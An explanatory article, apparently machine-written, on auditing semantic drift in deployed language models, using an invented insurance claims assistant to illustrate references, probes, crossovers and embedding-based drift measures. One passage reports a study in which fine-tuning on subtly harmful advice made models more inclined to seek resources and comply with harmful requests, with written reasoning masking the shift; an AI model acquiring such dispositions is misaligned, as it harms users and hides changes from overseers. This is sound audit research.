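# Measuring semantic drift in deployed language systems for audit

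## What semantic drift is and how it arises in a deployed system

Semantic drift is a change over time in the meaning a word or phrase has in a system, relative to a stated reference. The reference can be a policy glossary, ordinary human usage or an earlier version of the same system.

In an invented example, a home insurer runs a claims assistant on a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. The assistant reads customers' messages, labels them and drafts replies. The insurer's policy defines an "urgent" claim as one involving a danger to health or shelter within 24 hours. In March the assistant gives that label to claims from a family without heating in a frost and a tenant whose ceiling is coming down. By September it also gives the label to a claim from a customer with a scratched table who wants a quick reply before travelling,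 although nobody has edited the policy and the word in the log is still "urgent".

People disagree about whether a language model means anything by its words. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, cites a definition of meaning as the relation between a piece of language and something outside language, and argues that these models do not know what words mean. An auditor can leave that dispute open and, for the purpose of measurement, define what the assistant means by "urgent" by three observable things: the text it puts around the word, the definition it gives when asked, and the claims it labels urgent.

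### Changes that look like semantic drift

Lexical drift is a change in how often a system uses particular words, whether or not their meaning changes. After an update, the assistant might write "promptly" where it used to write "soon", and customers would get the same service. Word-overlap scores detect this kind of change. One of them, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports similarities from 0.44 to 0.97 in its experiments, and cautions that the score counts a harmless paraphrase as drift and can miss a subtle shift of meaning. If the assistant writes "We have marked your claim as urgent" in both March and September, the two sentences score 1.0 even if the claims were about different things.

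A change of topic also alters the text around a word. In winter the assistant writes "urgent" near "boiler" and "pipe", and after a hailstorm it writes the word near "roof" and "skylight", but the policy's definition of the word stays the same. Outdated facts are a separate fault, which arises when the world changes and the system doesn't. For example, the assistant still gives out the number of a repair line that the insurer closed in June.

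Then there is a plain fall in accuracy. Customers start to photograph damage with a new kind of camera, and the assistant misreads more of the pictures. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift, as Shi, Janowicz and colleagues note, while researchers who build machine-readable vocabularies for the web use the same phrase for a change in what a concept means. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) gives the machine-learning version as a formula: for some input $X$ with correct answer $y$,

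$$P_t(X,y) \neq P_{t+1}(X,y),$$

so inputs and their correct answers no longer occur together as often as they did. Its example is face recognition during the coronavirus pandemic, when masks appeared. Accuracy can also hold steady while a meaning drifts. If the insurer's test set contains no impatient customers, the assistant can keep its old score on it however loosely it now uses "urgent".

Some papers instead use "semantic drift" to mean the loss of quality within one long generated text. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) had LLaMa2-70B write 500 short biographies and found the point in each that best separated correct facts from incorrect ones. They then averaged the share of correct facts before that point with the share of incorrect facts after it. The mean score was 0.78, where 1 would mean that every fact before the point was correct and every fact after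 it was incorrect. A model could show this pattern in every biography for years without any change in the meanings of the words it uses.

### Label, definition and cases

A term has three parts that can change separately. Wang, Schlobach and Klein (2011), in *Concept drift and how to identify it*, call them the label (the word itself), the intension (the properties that define the concept) and the extension (the things it covers). In their example of the European Union, the label changed from "European Community" to "European Union", the intension changed as an economic association became a political one, and the extension changed as countries joined, with membership growing from 25 to 27 between 2006 and 2007 alone.

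The same can happen at the insurer:

- The label moves if the insurer renames "urgent" claims "priority one" and changes nothing else.
- The definition moves if the insurer extends 24 hours to 36. The cases stay put if no claim on file happens to fall between the two limits.
- The cases move if the assistant starts to include customers who want a fast reply, under the old label and with the old definition still in the glossary.

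Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues argue in *On the Semantics of Concept Drift* that not all of these changes count as drift. They reserve the term for a change in a concept's definition and associations while its core stays the same. Births and slaughters change the set of pigs without changing the concept of a pig, and a new government doesn't change the concept of government. When the English word "cute" went from meaning "clever" to "cunning" to "sweet", they argue, the word moved from one concept to the next while the concepts stayed the same. They class this as replacement.

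Their objection is sound when the set of cases changes because the world does. For example, a cold night that triples the number of urgent claims is not evidence of drift. The objection has less force when the claims are held fixed. If the assistant reads the same message about the scratched table in March and September, and calls it routine the first time and urgent the second, a change in the world can't explain the new verdict. The rule that the assistant in effect follows has probably changed, though an auditor has to rule out the possibility that its answers vary from run to run.

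Asking the assistant to define "urgent" will not show how it applies the word. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models which define a concept correctly often fail to apply it when they classify, write or edit examples. The claims assistant could recite the 24-hour rule word for word and still mark the scratched table urgent in its next message.

### Meaning from context

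Most automatic measures of drift rely on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings, rather than on an examination of cases. *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) credits the hypothesis to the linguist Zellig Harris, whose example was that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up in almost the same surroundings as a collection of real utterances grows. The hypothesis also works in reverse, so words with similar meanings should appear in similar contexts. Drift measures depend on inferring similar meanings from similar contexts, which is the more problematic direction.

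Opposites are the standard problem because they can appear in identical contexts, as in "We have marked your claim as urgent" and "We have marked your claim as routine." *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) found that strongly contrasting pairs, like near-synonyms, occur in similar contexts more than other word pairs do. Synonymy is also hard to recover. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) found that language models perform poorly on it and treats this as evidence against the hypothesis, though it adds that excluding the easy pairs, those that share a dictionary form, may partly explain the result.

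For an audit, the larger gap is between the text and the cases it describes. If the assistant starts calling a scratched table "urgent" in the same polite sentence it uses for a burst pipe, the word's meaning has changed even though the surrounding text has not. The reverse error can occur when topics change. A hailstorm, for example, changes the contexts in which "urgent" appears but not its meaning. Zichert and Simons (2026), in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, describe a related gap between words and the concepts behind them, and insist that a numerical pattern needs interpretation before it supports a claim.

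### Embeddings, distances and chance

An embedding represents a word or text as a list of numbers, so that similar uses have similar lists. A static embedding gives a word one list for a whole body of text, while a contextual embedding gives each occurrence its own list, based on the sentence around it. In a toy example with two numbers, the first could represent how much the surrounding text concerns danger and the second how much it concerns a quick reply. Real embeddings have a hundred numbers or more, and the individual numbers are seldom this easy to interpret.

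Cosine distance compares the directions of two embeddings. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. For example, suppose the embedding of "urgent" is (1, 0) in March and (0.8, 0.6) in September. Both embeddings have length 1, so the cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the distance is 0.2.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another:

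$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Here $P$ is what happened and $Q$ is the prediction. Suppose that in March 90% of the uses of "urgent" referred to danger and 10% to a quick reply, and that in September the split was even. Using March's shares to predict September's gives a divergence of 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. A perfect prediction would give 0. Swapping the two months gives about 0.53 bits, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to state its direction. The divergence is infinite if a meaning that appears in September had zero probability in March.

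A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing had changed. For example, an auditor reads four uses of "urgent" from March, all about danger, and four from September, all about a quick reply. If the date made no difference, any four of the eight uses were equally likely to be the September ones. There are 70 ways to pick four from eight, and only one contains all four quick-reply uses, so the p-value is 1/70, about 0.014. This is not the probability that the meaning stayed the same. It also doesn't measure the size of the change, because with enough data even a trivial shift yields a tiny p-value.

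### Where change enters

A language model's output depends on its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it processes text, and on all the text available to it when it answers. A change in either can change the output.

| What changes | How "urgent" could move (invented cases) | Where to look for a trace |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The provider's new model draws a wider line around "urgent" | The provider's notices, if there are any |
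| System prompt: standing instructions before every conversation | A manager adds "treat every customer's time as precious" | The insurer's version history |
| Retrieved documents: texts the system looks up before it answers | A marketing guide that promises everyone "urgent attention" enters the search index | The document store, if the insurer keeps old copies |
| Different users | A new phone app brings in customers who write "urgent" over small matters | Incoming messages |
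| Further training | The insurer trains the model on past replies that use the word loosely | Training records |
| Text from other agents | A scheduling program writes "urgent" for any same-day slot, and the assistant follows suit | Messages between the programs |

New weights are the hardest cause of drift for the insurer to see. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) points out that the underlying model can change without any change to the system's code or input. The best evidence is in *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), which had language models decide whether to fund a startup and how much to invest, varying only the founder's name and university. One OpenAI model was still available under the same dated name a year later. Facchini sent it identical prompts, 5,400 in each round, and the nine effects of gender, origin and education differed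 jointly between the rounds (p = 0.005). A repeat after five weeks showed no detectable change.

The result is limited because no single effect survived the strictest correction for multiple tests, the first round has no record of which model answered, and the outputs do not reveal whether the provider changed how it ran the model or replaced it. The result also concerns bias, so it supports the claim that behaviour behind a fixed name can change, but it is not direct evidence about the meaning of a word. Providers do acknowledge both kinds of change. According to the documents that Facchini collected, OpenAI states that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can alter the output of an unchanged model, and Google redirected requests for one Gemini version to its successor in October 2026.

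Further training can change a model's behaviour well outside the task it was trained for. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and both became more inclined to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests. When one of the models reasoned in writing before answering, its answers looked normal until more than three-quarters of the training data was harmful, but the same weights showed a steady shift when reasoning was turned off. Although Kaplan studied dispositions rather than vocabulary, the practical point carries over that an operator who changes the reasoning setting to save money can expose a change that earlier checks did not show. Reinforcement learning, which rewards results, can also pull a model's reasoning text away from ordinary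 language.

Semantic drift can arise because users bring their own meanings to a system. *Monitoring Term Drift Based on Semantic Consistency in an Evolving Vector Field* (2015) counts it as drift when different communities reinterpret the same concept in different contexts. Human usage in general also changes, so the reference meaning against which drift is measured may need a date.

Evidence of semantic drift among agents that read each other's text is suggestive at most. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, tracked words on MoltBook, a forum where language-model agents write the posts. The mean cosine distance between a word's embedding in one week and the next was 0.2255, against 0.120 on the human forum Reddit. On PTT, a Taiwanese forum, it was 0.1113 from month to month. MoltBook's higher score is weak evidence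 that the agents were changing each other's meanings. The forum's conversations did not update the agents' weights, and one week's movement did not significantly predict the next week's. The score was also elevated when the researchers shuffled the dates of the texts, which suggests that part of the gap is ordinary variability. An agent can still adopt a usage from text it is currently reading, but the study does not isolate this effect.

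### Why a silent change matters

Logs, policies and explanations work as evidence only if their words keep their meaning. Suppose the insurer reports how many urgent claims it answers within two hours. In March there are 100, all of them emergencies, and it answers 90 in time. In September the assistant labels 250 claims urgent: 100 emergencies and 150 requests for a quick reply. The insurer answers all 150 requests in time but only 80 of the emergencies. Every log entry is authentic, yet the reported rate rises from 90% to 92% while the number of households with emergencies waiting more than two hours rises from 10 to 20.

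A policy can also fail this way without any change to its wording. "Send a repairer to every urgent claim" stays in force, but repairers now go out for scratched tables because the assistant marks those claims urgent. The assistant's explanations don't reveal the change either, because "I marked this claim urgent under the policy" reads the same before and after it. Insurance supervisors are at least aware of the general problem. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, defines "Model Drift."

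Drift can also make past audits out of date. New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year. Facchini found no provider contract that guaranteed a stable model or promised notice of changes, and argues that an audit result describes something the provider controls as it was on a particular date. If an auditor confirmed in March that the assistant applied "urgent" correctly, that finding applies to March, and the auditor can't tell from the finding alone when it stopped being true.

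## Fixing the reference and collecting comparable outputs

Before measuring anything, an auditor of the claims assistant has to choose a reference: the insurer's written definition of "urgent", ordinary human usage, or the assistant as it was in March. The same September labels can pass against one reference and fail against another.

### Choosing a reference

| Reference | Question it answers | What it can hide |
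|---|---|---|
| Written definition | Does the assistant follow the policy? | Cases the definition doesn't settle |
| Human usage | Do customers and staff understand the word as the assistant uses it? | Breaches of a policy that is narrower than everyday speech |
| Earlier version of the system | Has the assistant changed? | Errors that both versions share |

An earlier version is a convenient reference because the insurer needs only its stored outputs, but comparing against it misses errors that both versions make. For example, if the March and September assistants both give the urgent label to anyone who mentions a flight, the insurer will find no drift even though every one of those labels breaks the policy.

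The insurer can also miss slow drift if it replaces its baseline every month. The baseline is the dated set of outputs with which it compares later ones. If the share of wrong labels rises by two percentage points a month, each check shows a two-point change, but after a year the share has risen by 24 points. The insurer should keep using the first baseline after adding newer ones.

Everyday human usage is the natural reference for the replies, because the customers who read them haven't seen the insurer's glossary. It is a poor reference for the "urgent" label, because people also call a request urgent when they only want a quick answer. A comparison with everyday usage could therefore accept that label for the scratched table.

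For the label, the written definition has to come first, because the label determines who gets a repairer. But putting the definition in the assistant's instructions doesn't guarantee that the assistant uses it. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) tested models with correct and incorrect label definitions, and found that sensitivity to the definition varied by model and task. LLaMA-3 improved steadily as the definitions went from incorrect to correct, while Mistral-7B was strongly affected by their accuracy, especially in specialised fields. The paper suggests that models depend more on a supplied definition when their training contained little about the field. If so, a definition has less effect on how the model applies "urgent" than on how it applies a technical insurance term, because the everyday word appears so often in its training data.

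An auditor also needs a control to test whether the definition has any effect. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation in which the prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning, included control prompts without the new meaning. With these prompts, models gave the word's familiar translation in 85.56% of cases where the sentence suited the word but only 71.00% where it did not, so an odd sentence alone sometimes changed the translation. At the insurer, the equivalent control is to send the same test claims with and without the policy text. If the verdicts are the same both times, the auditor can't credit the policy text for the correct ones.

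### Building the vocabulary file

A reference vocabulary lists the terms whose meaning is to stay fixed, each with a definition and recorded examples. The insurer can build one in five steps:

1. Select the terms on which decisions turn. Staff go through each action the assistant can trigger, such as sending a repairer or refusing a payment, and note the words that trigger it. "Urgent" and "accidental damage" belong on the list. "Promptly" doesn't, because nothing depends on it.
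2. Write a definition that a newcomer could apply. "Within 24 hours" needs a starting point, for example the arrival of the customer's message.
3. Record clear, excluded and borderline cases, preferably real messages without the personal details.
4. Have two claims handlers judge the cases separately, then record their disagreements along with the final rulings.
5. Date the file and freeze it.

A completed entry might look like this:

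| Field | Entry for "urgent" (invented) |
|---|---|
| Definition | A danger to health or shelter within 24 hours of the message's arrival |
| Decisions that depend on it | Sending a repairer; the two-hour response target |
| Clear cases | A family has no heating in a frost. A tenant's ceiling is coming down. |
| Excluded cases | A customer with a scratched table wants a reply before travelling. A message headed "URGENT" asks for a copy of the policy. A customer wants repayment for a burst pipe that a plumber has already fixed. |
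| Borderline cases, with rulings | The boiler has failed on a mild day and frost is due in 30 hours: not urgent, check again tomorrow. The power is off and the fridge holds insulin: urgent. The front door won't lock tonight: urgent, though one handler disagreed. |
| Neighbouring terms | "Emergency" has the same meaning. "Priority" refers only to a place in the queue. |
| Version | 1.0, frozen 2 March 2026, approved by the head of claims |

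The excluded cases matter as much as the clear ones, because an assistant that calls everything urgent gets every clear case right. A small shift in the boundary is likely to show up first in the borderline cases, but verdicts on those cases are also the most likely to vary by chance.

Recording disagreements is worthwhile because people differ over meaning even when they have guidelines. In *Beyond Perplexity* (Luden, 2023), three fluent English speakers judged whether definitions fitted how words were used in sentences. Their agreement was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The handlers' own criteria may also shift over the months, and they can consult a written ruling to stay consistent.

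Freezing the file means that nobody edits version 1.0. The insurer can store a checksum with it, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a character. If the insurer later extends 24 hours to 36, it issues version 2.0, and the auditor scores the stored outputs under both versions. Suppose 40 of 200 stored labels violate version 1.0 and 25 violate version 2.0. Because the outputs are the same, the difference of 15 comes from the rule change and not from an improvement in the assistant.

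### When human usage moves

Human usage changes without notice, unlike a policy, which changes on a known date. Language models may now be one cause of changes in usage. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 papers from July 2023 to the end of 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the gap between the periods helps separate writing from before and after its release.

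They also took 3,000 passages from the earlier papers and had GPT-3.5-turbo improve them, using prompts based on ones colleagues and students said they used. The subject of each passage stayed the same, so any difference between original and rewrite came from the model. Many of the general words whose frequency changed most in the published papers also changed in frequency in the rewrites, while technical terms mostly did not. This supports the view that language models caused part of the change in style.

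To study meaning, Miletić and Falk measured how similar a word's embedding was to those of its 100 nearest neighbours. A higher average similarity suggests that writers use the word in a narrower range of contexts. For each word they examined, they then took up to 1,000 sentences per period and sorted the word's contextual embeddings into eight groups.

The meaning of "ensure" became narrower. In one group of sentences, 65% of which came from the earlier period, it had a broad sense and appeared in many contexts. In another group, with 57% from the later period, it meant "guarantee", usually about the quality of something such as a dataset. The meaning of "utilize" became slightly broader. It meant "use to the fullest potential" in a group with 60% earlier sentences, and simply "make use of" in a group with 56% later sentences.

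These shifts are modest, since a group unrelated to time would contain about 50% from each period if both periods supplied equal numbers of sentences. The evidence that models caused these shifts is also weaker than the evidence about frequency, because Miletić and Falk measured the changes in meaning only in the published papers, not in the rewrites. The study covers one field and one language.

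Model-assisted writing also makes it harder to collect a sample of human usage. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human and model revisions of the same essays. GPT-5-mini moved the essays further in embedding space than human revisers did, and mostly in a common direction, even when instructed to make minimal edits. A sample of recent "human" text may therefore contain a good deal of model output, and the assistant's agreement with it may partly reflect patterns common to similar models. Text from before November 2022 largely avoids this problem but becomes more out of date every year.

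A model's knowledge of usage ends at its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, unless the prompt or a retrieved document supplies something newer. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, asked 21 models to define new Korean words. The 13 proprietary models defined an average of 34.7% of the words that predated their cutoffs and 11.1% of later words. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most recent models in the test, defined 57.5% of the earlier words and 19.5% of the later ones. A single example sentence raised the proprietary average for later words to 31.2%, so context can partly compensate for the cutoff.

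Kim and colleagues left out old words with new meanings because it is hard to date when a new meaning becomes conventional. An auditor of "urgent" faces this kind of change. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) includes such words among its Chinese test items, and the best of its 18 models, Kimi-K2.5, scored 67.74% on writing definitions across all item types.

Luden tested directly whether changes in meaning make a model less accurate. Luden took T5-base, a small model with training data from April 2019, and trained it further to define words in context. The test sentences came from Twitter and Reddit, half from before May 2019 and half from after. For 20 words whose use had changed, such as "corona" and "lockdown", the share of correct definitions fell from 37.5% on the earlier sentences to 23.75% on the later ones. For 20 stable words, it fell from 66.25% to 61.25%.

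The direction of the difference fits the idea that changes in meaning cause extra errors, but each percentage is based on only 80 sentences. The model got 11 fewer definitions right for the changed words and 4 fewer for the stable ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. The changed words were also much harder for the model in the earlier period, perhaps because they were rarer then.

*Semantic Shift Stability* (Ishihara, Takahashi and Shirai, 2022) had earlier found a similar link using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. According to Luden's summary, performance on this measure fell more in years when word meanings were less stable. In Luden's test, however, perplexity had almost no relation to whether a definition was right. An insurer that monitors only perplexity could therefore miss a misunderstood word or worry about one that the assistant handles well.

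A frozen assistant can drift relative to human usage because human usage changes. An auditor who uses human text as the reference should date each sample and compare the assistant's September outputs with the human samples from both March and September. If the outputs match the March sample but differ from the September one, it is more likely that human usage changed than that the assistant did.

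### Fixed probes and live traffic

A probe is a prompt that the auditor sends unchanged to the system at each date. If the auditor sends the scratched-table message at both dates, for example, a change of customers can't explain a difference in the outputs. The weakness of probes is their coverage, since a set from March contains nothing from customers who arrived with the new phone app in June.

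The best-known early study of change in deployed chatbots, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), used repeated tests of this kind to compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models got worse at some tasks and better at others. GPT-4 followed fewer user instructions in June, while GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change in this respect. As Kaplan notes, the study also reported how often one version disagreed with itself when asked again (2.8% and 7.0%). The models are now old, but it is still useful to ask the same questions on two dates and repeat them within one date for comparison.

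A sample of live traffic covers what customers currently ask, but it mixes changes in the assistant with changes in its users. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how large changes in users' prompts can be. Their method, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of a million real prompts to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They compared 192 pairs of English prompt sets from different times, user groups and places. Their main score, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning that two collections of text are more alike.

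| Comparison | Average MAUVE | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples of prompts | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| Different times | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user groups | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Different places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The last two columns come from comparisons between two copies of the same base model. Seegmiller and Preum trained the first copy on prompts from another time, group or place, and the second on prompts from the same source as the test. GPT-4o judged which copy answered better or whether they tied. Across 81 models, the first copy lost 73% of comparisons on average. This figure doesn't measure how much performance fell.

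The much narrower margin of 44% to 37% is the relevant result for an audit over time. The two copies in those contests were trained on prompts from overlapping periods, which probably kept them close. The MAUVE scores also don't predict the losses well across the three comparisons. Prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between time periods, yet losses were twice as frequent between user groups.

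LENS gives good reason to expect that the messages an assistant receives will change within a year, but it doesn't measure the meaning of any word. When Seegmiller and Preum read a small sample of prompts themselves, the later ones tended to be longer and to give more explicit instructions about format. Such a change would alter what an assistant writes without changing its definition of "urgent".

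The insurer should therefore collect both kinds of evidence. It can send the frozen probes every month and draw, say, 200 live messages at random by the same rule each time. The live sample should include claims that the assistant did not label urgent, because otherwise the auditor would miss emergencies that the assistant had stopped labelling urgent. The insurer can add probes for new kinds of message in a separate, dated block, so that the original block remains comparable. It should store every output with the date, the model's name and settings, the system prompt and any documents the assistant retrieved.

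### Asking more than once

A single answer to each probe is not enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently a minute later. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* measured this by running two models repeatedly and dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice, the ratio was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini, which would be about seven different answers in 30 runs, and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B.

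Small changes to the prompt's wording raised the figures to 0.57 and 0.27. At temperature 0.7, almost every run of either model produced a new answer. Auditors should therefore use exactly the same probe text and temperature on both dates.

These counts, like the study's Jaccard scores, are based only on wording, so they don't show how often the meaning varied. The study is also small, has a single author, and gives inconsistent details about the Llama model, so its exact figures may not apply to other systems.

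If the insurer runs each probe only once per date, a small shift can look like a complete reversal. Suppose the assistant calls the scratched table urgent in 30% of runs in March and 40% in September. With one run at each date, there is a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) of seeing "routine" first and "urgent" second. Ten or more runs per probe at each date give a better estimate of both rates. Repeated runs on the same date also provide data for the noise floor, which is the drift score when nothing relevant has changed.

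### Separating the model's effect from the users'

Suppose the live samples show that the share of "urgent" uses meaning "wants speed" rose from 20% in March to 50% in September. In the meantime the provider released a new model and the phone app brought in new customers. A crossover separates the two causes by running each model on each set of prompts:

| | Old prompts (March) | New prompts (September) |
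|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 45% |
| New model | 25% | 50% |

Changing the model adds 5 points with either set of prompts (25 − 20 and 50 − 45). Changing the prompts adds 25 points with either model (45 − 20 and 50 − 25). The effects add up to the full 30-point rise, so five-sixths of it comes from the prompts.

Only the 5 points are evidence that the new model uses the word differently from the old one. This doesn't show that the assistant follows the written definition, which excludes customers who merely want speed. The old model would have reached 45% on September's messages, so it already had this fault in March, when fewer customers triggered it.

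The comparison works only if everything else stays the same, including the system prompt and the retrieved documents. Using the first message of each conversation, as Seegmiller and Preum did, is safest because a customer's later messages respond to what the assistant has just written.

A full crossover needs access to the old model, and providers retire old models. If the insurer has kept March's prompts and outputs, it can still run the new model on the old prompts and so fill three of the four cells. It can't find out how the old model would have handled the new customers. If that missing figure were 22% instead of 45%, the other three cells would be the same, but the new model would account for 28 of the 50 points on September's messages, and the change of customers would have moved the old model's figure by only 2 points.

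The insurer can avoid this gap by running both models on current messages before the provider withdraws the old one, but it needs notice from the provider to do so. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the insurer can keep a copy and fill in the missing cell at any time.

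## Measuring how far a word's meaning has moved

An auditor could read every message, count the uses of "urgent", and find that the share referring to speed rose from 20% to 50% between March and September, while the share referring to danger fell from 80% to 50%. With dozens of terms and thousands of messages a month, the auditor needs an automatic measure, and the available measures can produce very different results for the same change.

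### One vector per word

One approach gives "urgent" one static embedding (a single vector) for March and another for September, then measures the cosine distance between them. Programs such as word2vec learn these vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs place the same words in different coordinate systems. *Compass-aligned Distributional Embeddings for Studying Semantic Differences across Corpora* (Bianchi, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2020) compares the result to two maps of the same country drawn by different cartographers without a compass. The maps look alike, but one is rotated by an unknown angle relative to the other.

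For example, the March run might put "urgent" at (1, 0) and "routine" at (0, 1), while the September run puts them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The cosine distance between the two vectors for "urgent" is 1, a large value, even though neither word has moved relative to the other. Rotating the September vectors a quarter turn clockwise reproduces the March vectors exactly.

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, set out the standard solution:

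1. Train embeddings on each period separately.
2. Find the rotation that brings the two sets of vectors as close together as possible.
3. Apply it, then take the cosine distance between each word's two vectors.

The second step has a formula:

$$R=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|QW_1-W_2\|_F$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ contain the vectors of all the shared words, one per column, and the double bars denote the square root of the summed squared differences. The condition $Q^\top Q=I$ restricts $Q$ to rotations and reflections, which preserve the angles between word vectors from the same period.

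The weakness is that the second step fits the rotation to the old positions of all the words, including those whose meaning has changed. Suppose the true vector of "urgent" moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), a distance of 0.2, while "routine" stays at (0, 1). With only these two words, the best rotation turns the September vectors by about 18 degrees, half the angle that "urgent" moved. Both words then score 0.05, which is a quarter of the true change in "urgent" and a false change in "routine".

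Thousands of stable words make this distortion much smaller, but it can remain when a whole group of words changes. *Fake it Till You Make it* (2021) discusses the same problem with the word "bit", which gained the sense of a binary digit, and proposes aligning the periods on stable landmark words alone. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala across several centuries, used 210 anchor words in this way. The insurer could pick words that have no reason to change, such as "kitchen" and "Tuesday".

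Repeated text causes another kind of error. Hamilton and colleagues used word2vec to list the ten words that had moved furthest in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s, and judged that seven of them had really changed meaning. "Romance" made the list because the scanned covers of some novels carried advertisements. At the insurer, a new footer that reads "For urgent help, call this number" would shift the vector of "urgent" in the same way.

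Static embeddings also need a lot of text. Hamilton and colleagues tested whether word2vec could recover known historical shifts. With 850 billion words from Google Books, word2vec got the direction of every shift right, and 88.9% of the shifts were statistically significant. With a cleaner collection of 410 million words, the figures fell to 87.5% and 50%. An assistant that writes 3,000 replies of 100 words each month produces 300,000 words, which is far too little for this method. Averaging can reduce the randomness of training, but it can't make up for missing text. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* (2022) trained 80 sets of embeddings for each period, aligned them and used each word's mean position.

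Bianchi and colleagues' own method, Compass-Aligned Distributional Embeddings (CADE), aligns the periods during training instead of rotating their vectors afterward. Word2vec learns two sets of vectors. CADE first trains both sets on all the periods together, then freezes one set as a "compass" and retrains the other on each period separately. Every period's vectors are trained against the same frozen set, so they share a coordinate system. The alignment is reliable only if the periods share much of their vocabulary, which is likely for one assistant's output in March and September.

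A simpler variant starts each period from the jointly trained vectors and lets both sets change. A word that occurs only a few times in a period then receives little training and stays near its starting point, so it can appear stable for lack of data.

A word's frequency may also affect its score in other ways. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that frequent words change more slowly and that words with many senses change faster. Zichert and Simons report that Dubossarsky and colleagues later cautioned that the models and evaluation procedures may produce some patterns of this kind. An auditor should therefore compare the score of "urgent" with those of words about as common.

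Even with perfect alignment and plenty of text, one vector per period merges all the senses of a word. A word that means danger half the time and speed the other half can get the same vector as a word with a single meaning in between.

### Shared neighbours

The auditor can avoid alignment altogether by comparing lists of words. Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, train embeddings on each body of text separately, list the $k$ words nearest to the target in each, and count the words that appear on both lists:

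$$\text{score}_k(w)=-\,|N_1^k(w)\cap N_2^k(w)|$$

The minus sign gives words with fewer shared neighbours a higher score. Each list comes from a single set of embeddings, so the difference between the two coordinate systems doesn't affect the score.

The lists also help to explain a score. In tweets by older celebrities, the neighbours of "dam" included "river" and "reservoir", while in tweets by younger ones they included "damm" and "huh". An auditor who sees "soon" and "reply" replace "boiler" and "flood" in the list for "urgent" has a good idea of what to look for in the messages.

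Gonen and colleagues trained embeddings twice on the same text, from different random starts, and checked how well the two lists of most-changed words agreed. The neighbour method gave more consistent lists than rotation in every comparison. Consistent lists can still be inaccurate, however, and on one small German test set the rotation method agreed better with human ratings.

They used 1,000 neighbours per word, because long lists are more stable than short ones. They also dropped words that occurred fewer than 200 times, and their smallest body of text had 42 million words. The insurer's replies might contain "urgent" 200 times a month, but most of the words around it would be too rare to have reliable vectors.

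The method is insensitive to groups of words that move together. Gonen and colleagues consider this an advantage because personal names often shift as a group for no meaningful reason, but it means an audit can miss real drift. If the assistant starts to use "urgent", "emergency" and "immediate" more loosely at the same time, the words remain neighbours and the score may hardly change. As with any measure based on context, a change of topic can also make a word's meaning appear to have moved when it has not.

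### One vector per use

Contextual embeddings suit the insurer better, because they need no training on its own text. An encoder is a language model that represents text rather than writing it. It uses the words on both sides of the target, as Zichert and Simons explain, which helps with a message such as "Urgent: the ceiling is coming down", where all the useful information comes afterwards. The auditor proceeds in three steps:

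1. Collect uses of "urgent" from each month, along with related forms such as "urgently".
2. Run every sentence through the same encoder and save the vector it gives for the word.
3. Compare the March vectors with the September ones.

The two groups need no alignment because one fixed model produces both. If the insurer replaces the encoder, it has to process the March text again. It should also decide in advance which layer to take the vectors from, because each layer gives different vectors. *Modeling Semantic Change through Large Language Models* (Periti, 2024) found that the last layer, the usual choice, is typically not the best for detecting change.

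A few hundred uses a month may be enough for a rough comparison. But if the assistant uses the word in the same stock sentence every time, the auditor should give the encoder the customer's message together with the reply.

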